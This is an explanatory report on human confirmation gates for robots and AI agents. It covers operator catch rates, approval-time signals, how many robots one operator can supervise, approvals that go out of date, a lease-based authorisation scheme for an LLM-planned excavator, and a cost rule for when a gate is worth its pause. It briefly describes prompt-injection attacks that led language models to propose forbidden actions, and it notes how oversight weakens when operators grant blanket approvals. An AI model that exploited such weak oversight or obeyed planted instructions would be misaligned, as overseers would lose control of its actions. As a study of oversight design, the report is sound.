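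Chen and Howe had less success with artificial images that resembled tumours. They added enough known targets to raise the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent, then compared this method with having two people check each image. People found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing improvement in their ability to tell images with a target from those without. If people confirming robot commands responded the same way, they would refuse more correct commands.

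A few tests can't measure one person's catch rate precisely. An operator who catches 7 of 10 planted errors could have a true rate from about 35 to 93 per cent. With 35 out of 50, the range narrows to about 55 to 82 per cent. If 10 of every 1,000 requests contained planted errors, an operator who handled 1,000 commands a day would provide 50 results in a working week.

### Decision times and rejection rates

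The approval log provides warning signs that are easier to collect. An operator who approves a six-part request in half a second can't have read it. But an experienced operator may need less time than a beginner, so a change in one person's approval times is more informative than a single cutoff for everyone.

*Habituation at the Gate* found that as reviewers gained experience, their reviews took 3.5 times as long to arrive, even though they commented less. The researchers think that the changes waited longer in a queue and received less inspection. A robot's log should therefore record how long a request waits before the operator opens it separately from how long it stays open.

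Making the operator wait before confirming a command is unlikely to be enough to prevent automatic approval. Becker and colleagues report that making people wait before answering did not remove the low-prevalence effect in earlier experiments. People can spend the extra seconds thinking about something else. Chen and Howe note that letting people correct their last answer prevents some misses in easy searches, where they press the wrong button out of habit, but not in difficult ones. A robot could allow for such slips by delaying each approved command briefly so that the operator can cancel it.

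An operator's rejection rate is useful only when compared with an estimate of how often the robot is wrong. If an audit finds 20 errors in every 1,000 commands and the operator has rejected none, the operator is missing all of them. If the audit finds one error in 10,000, a month without a rejection may be appropriate.

### Rotation and fewer requests

Anthropic's figures suggest that changing operators every hour would help much less than it does in Turan's model. In the model, five fresh reviewers, each with a capacity of 25, could check all 125 actions without any decline. In Anthropic's test, the catch rate would have been about 17 per cent instead of 13.6 if every planted command had reached a tester early in a session. Rest helps a tired operator, but someone who returns from a break still expects the next command to be correct.

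Sending the operator fewer requests reduces both tiredness and the expectation that every command will be correct, provided that the requests include most of the wrong commands. In the earlier example, a rule that referred 80 per cent of the wrong commands caught as many as confirming everything only if the operator's catch rate rose from 70 to 87.5 per cent. The radiologists improved by about that much, from finding 70 per cent of cancers at work to 88 per cent in the laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. For half the referred commands to be wrong, an automatic check would have to refer only 32 of 1,000 commands, including 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The operator would then have 968 fewer commands to review, though few checks are likely to be this selective.

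Operators who receive too many requests may find their own ways to reduce them. According to Anthropic, 5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let every shell command run without approval. Another 43 per cent had allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. Wang and colleagues warn that such standing permissions quietly widen what an agent can do unchecked. A button marked "always approve grasps" would do the same in the container hall, because permission an operator gave beside empty drums would still apply beside the acid.

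## What the pause costs and when it is worth paying

People who switch off approval requests are avoiding real drawbacks. The container robot does no work while it waits for an answer, and the operator can't help other robots while studying its request. Conditions in the hall can also change before the arm moves, so a command that the operator was right to approve may no longer be safe.

### How many robots one person can serve

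In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use two durations to estimate how many robots one person can run. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person must then spend on that robot.

number of robots = NT / IT + 1

The fraction is the number of other robots the operator can help while the first one works alone. The formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add the time a robot spends waiting (WT):

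number of robots = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Suppose a container robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. Its designers add a gate that sends a confirmation request every 15 seconds, and each request takes 5 seconds to answer.

| Arrangement | Time alone | Attention | Waiting | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 60 s | 10 s | 0 s | 7 |
| Gate, answered at once | 15 s | 5 s | 0 s | 4 |
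| Gate, answered after a wait | 15 s | 5 s | 5 s | 2.5 |

The confirmation gate leaves the robot's capability unchanged but makes it stop after 15 seconds, however well it is doing. The robot could run longer before stopping if each command covered more, such as a whole grasp instead of a single movement. Making the robot more capable would not extend that time.

Five seconds may also be too low an estimate. Mitchell and colleagues describe four parts of an interaction: finding the robot that needs help, recalling what it was doing, working out what it should do, and giving it the command. An "approve" button shortens the last two. The operator still has to switch from one robot's job to another's, and Olsen and Goodrich expect this to take more effort as the number of robots grows.

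The revised formula counts waiting as time the operator is busy, which is reasonable when nobody has noticed the request. But a robot in a queue is waiting because the operator is helping another one, so in that case the formula probably gives too low a number. The original formula gives too high a number, since an operator with four of these robots would be busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Applying that limit to four robots gives 2.8, so both approaches suggest two or three.

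Cummings and Mitchell applied the revised formula to the harder sessions of the MIT drone experiment, where most of the waiting came from operators losing awareness of the situation. Including the waits lowered the number of drones an operator was predicted to handle by 36 per cent in the veto condition and by up to 67 per cent in the others. Every participant had four drones, so the experiment did not test whether people could handle the predicted number. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

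The limit also depends heavily on the job. In Porat and colleagues' studies, experienced military operators could supervise the technical condition of up to 15 drones but manage the missions and cameras of only three. Judging whether a gripper will close on the wet side of a drum is probably closer to managing missions and cameras.

### Seventy people and three thousand cars

Robotaxis have a much higher ratio of cars to workers because they seldom request help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously. If all the cars were on the road and a request took 30 seconds, the original formula would require each car to drive for 21 minutes between requests. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the cars do,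 because all seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to disclose how often their cars request help.

Both formulas use averages, so they don't show what happens when many robots send requests at once. This happened during the San Francisco blackout, according to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator. The cars had handled dark traffic signals since about noon, but at about 5 pm their requests began to far exceed the usual volume, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later.

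According to the filing, Waymo cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Only 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area that afternoon and evening, so some stopped more than once. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and said after the blackout that it was adjusting them to the size of its fleet. A confirmation step that works for ten robots may therefore fail with a thousand, even if each robot sends requests no more often than before. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. A robot operator could use a similar alert to send the fleet somewhere safe before a queue of requests forms.

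### Approvals that go out of date

An approval applies to the scene the operator saw. When the arm moves, that view is out of date by the total time it took for the image to arrive, the request to get through the queue, the operator to read it, and the answer to return.

The network usually adds the least delay. The companies that gave Markey's office figures reported average one-way delays of about 80 to 300 milliseconds, and a person who reads for 30 seconds adds at least a hundred times as much. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but says that nobody has established a limit for remote advice.

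Suppose changes in the hall that affect the robot's next command happen at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance of such a change within *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*t*/600), which is 0.8 per cent after 5 seconds and 9.5 per cent after a minute. Suppose also that 2 per cent of the robot's proposed commands are wrong. Even if the human caught all of them, a minute's wait would create more dangerous commands than the human prevented, unless the software checked the scene again before the robot moved.

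Companies told Markey's office that their cars make such checks. Zoox, for example, said its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. The office doubts these assurances because a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. But a check for outdated answers might not have helped there, because the answer was wrong from the start.

A new check also needs some tolerance, because a hydraulic arm sags slightly while it waits. If the software required the exact position the operator approved, it would keep asking for approval.

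### An excavator with a one-use permit

*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems for a simulated 30-tonne excavator whose plans come from a language model. The operator approves a mission, which specifies where the machine may dump soil, which skills it may use and what limits apply. Software then authorises each motion within that mission. The same method could also let a person approve each motion.

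When the language model proposes an action, separate software calculates the exact motion and checks it against the machine's mechanical limits. If the action also fits the mission, the software issues a single-use permit that Heydari Shahna and colleagues call a lease. The lease is a coded record of the action, the motion, the machine's position and the current version of the mission.

Just before the machine moves, the software checks that the lease is genuine, unused and in date, that the motion is the approved one, and that the operator still permits it. It also checks that no joint has drifted by more than about six degrees. Nobody can change the mission while these checks run, which prevents a change between the check and the motion.

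The software keeps checking every 10 milliseconds after the excavator starts moving. If the operator closes the dump site or a joint strays too far from its path, the software stops the machine, which then needs a new lease to continue.

Stopping is difficult because the bucket may hold more than a tonne and a half of soil. Heydari Shahna and colleagues calculate a smooth stop that also curls the bucket back to hold the soil. They compared this with the obvious method of freezing the planned motion at once, and with a system that checked permission only before the motion began. They simulated each system 40 times, with the operator's permission ending at ten different moments in each of four digging conditions.

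| Worst result | Checks only before moving | Freezes the motion | Smooth stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil dropped in the closed site if it closed before dumping began | 1.23 m³ | 0 | 0 |
| Soil dropped if it closed during dumping | 1.23 m³ | 0.24 m³ | 0.33 m³ |
| Backward swing after stopping | – | 24.9° | 0.05° |
| Time to settle | – | 6.3 s | 2.1 s |
| Peak swing torque, as a share of the limit | – | 102% | 74% |

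Freezing the motion spilled slightly less soil during dumping, but it overloaded the motor that turns the cab and made the loaded arm swing back by 25 degrees. Someone standing beside the machine could be in more danger from that stop than from the original motion. With the smooth stop, though, the arm may travel up to another 33 degrees before it comes to rest.

Other tests covered the gap between approval and motion. In one, the site closed half a second after the software approved a dump and about half a second before the machine started. A system that checked the mission only at approval dumped its whole load in the closed site. With the lease, the excavator held its load until the site reopened, then dumped it. The joints moved somewhat in all 52 delayed starts in these tests, so a rule requiring an exact match would have blocked every one.

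In a larger test of the software alone, the lease system blocked all 552 attacks and accepted all 120 legitimate requests. The system that did its full check only at approval let 120 attacks through. However, when instructions planted in a prompt caused two small language models to propose forbidden dumps, simpler checks of the mission's limits were enough to stop all of them. The lease is useful mainly when permission changes or someone substitutes another motion.

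These results come from a simulation in which the excavator paused while the software calculated each smooth stop, typically for 142 milliseconds. A real machine would keep moving during that time. The tests had no human participants, and the experimenters closed the site at set times, so the results do not show whether an operator would notice in time that the site needed closing.

The lease also records the machine's position but not the position of everything around it. If a forklift nudged container 14 after the operator approved a grasp, the robot's joints would still match the lease. A version for the container hall would need to record the container's position too, and cancel the approval if the container had moved.

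### A break-even rule

These costs are worth paying only if the gate prevents enough harm. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, based on how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm and what those errors cost. The same reasoning can compare a gate with an operator who watches the robot and has a stop button. It needs seven quantities:

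- *p* is the chance that a command is harmful
- *d* is the chance that the operator catches a harmful command at the gate
- *v* is the chance that a watching operator stops it in time
- *L* is the loss if the harm happens
- *c* is the cost of the pause
- *f* is the chance that the operator refuses a correct command
- *R* is the cost of that refusal.

With a watcher, the expected loss per command is *p*(1 − *v*)*L*. With a gate, it is *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, plus *c* for the pause and (1 − *p*)*fR* for needless refusals. The gate is therefore better when

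*p*(*d* − *v*)*L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fR*

The left side is the extra harm that the gate prevents, and the right side is what the gate costs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for having people check data that software has read from documents. There, the alternative is to accept the data unchecked, so nothing corresponds to *v*.

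Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful, a pause costs 1 unit of currency, the operator refuses 2 per cent of correct commands, and each such refusal costs 20 units. These and the other values in the table are invented, except the catch rate of 13.6 per cent, which is the share of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused.

| Case | *L* | *d* | *v* | Harm prevented per command | Cost per command | Net result |
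|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drum of acid | 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 15.00 | 1.40 | Gains 13.60 |
| An empty box | 500 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1.40 | Loses 1.25 |
| A drum of acid, with a careless approver | 50,000 | 0.136 | 0.2 | −3.20 | 1.40 | Loses 4.60 |

For the drum, the gate prevents more than ten times as much harm as it costs. It isn't worth using for the empty box, even with a faster screen, because needless refusals alone cost about 0.40 per command. With these catch rates, the gate breaks even when the potential loss is about 4,700.

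In the third case the gate does harm, because the operator would have caught more errors by watching. This assumes the gate replaces watching. If the operator approved a command and then watched as carefully as before, even a poor gate would catch some extra errors, though perhaps not enough to justify the pause. The harm arises when the operator is reading the next request while the arm carries out the last one.

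Whether confirmation is worth its cost also depends on how much work each command covers. Suppose moving one drum carries a total risk of one in 1,000, and the operator could confirm either the whole job or each of its forty motions. Confirming the whole job costs 1.40 and prevents 15 in expected harm. Confirming each motion costs about 56 and, if the catch rate stays the same, prevents no more harm.

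The chance of stopping a harmful action in time also varies between commands. An operator may have several seconds to stop a robot that is rolling slowly towards a shelf, but almost none once a drum has slipped from the gripper. The rule therefore favours a gate before the grasp and a stop button for the drive. It also favours a gate when one person watches ten robots, because *v* is then low.

Engineers will seldom know *p* accurately. For the drum, the gate is worth keeping if at least one command in about 10,700 is harmful. Engineers would need to see about 32,000 commands in a row without a harmful one to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below that. A shorter clean record is weak grounds for removing the gate.

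### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats *d* as fixed, but people check less carefully as requests multiply, so a request that is worthwhile by itself can make the others less effective. Suppose an operator confirms 100 drum grasps a day, and a manager adds 900 daily requests about empty boxes. If the catch rate for drums falls from 50 to 40 per cent, the expected loss rises by 500 a day. That is about 0.56 for each added request, nearly four times the 0.15 that each would prevent. Turan therefore argues that the threshold for asking should depend on how many requests the person has already had.

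Errors can also build on one another. If the robot puts container 14 in the space meant for container 15, its later commands rely on a false record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a theoretical model. In its example, the expected harm from an unreviewed action is only a third of the cost of reviewing it, so comparing those two figures alone would favour no review. Because unreviewed errors spread, however, the model supports reviewing about a fifth of actions. This result depends on an assumed rate of spread, which nobody has measured for robots.

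Waiting and stopping can be dangerous, as the excavator's backward swing shows, so the cost of the pause should include this risk. If the arm were holding a leaking drum, for example, and each pause had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of 50,000, the risk would add 5 to the cost of a request, and the gate in the first case would still be worth using. If the chance were one in 1,000, the risk would add 50, and the robot should put the drum down before it asks.

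Pauses can harm people who have no say in the design, such as the firefighters whom stalled Waymo cars blocked during the blackout. A company that counted only its own lost fares would set *c* far too low. Stalled machines also obstruct each other. Stanford CIS, an internet law research centre, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

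The rule also does not account for responsibility. A company, a court or an injured worker may want a named person to have agreed to a dangerous act, even where a gate loses money by this calculation. Adding a large sum to the gate's benefits for responsibility would not fix this, because the same sum would also justify a gate whose operator approves every command without reading it.
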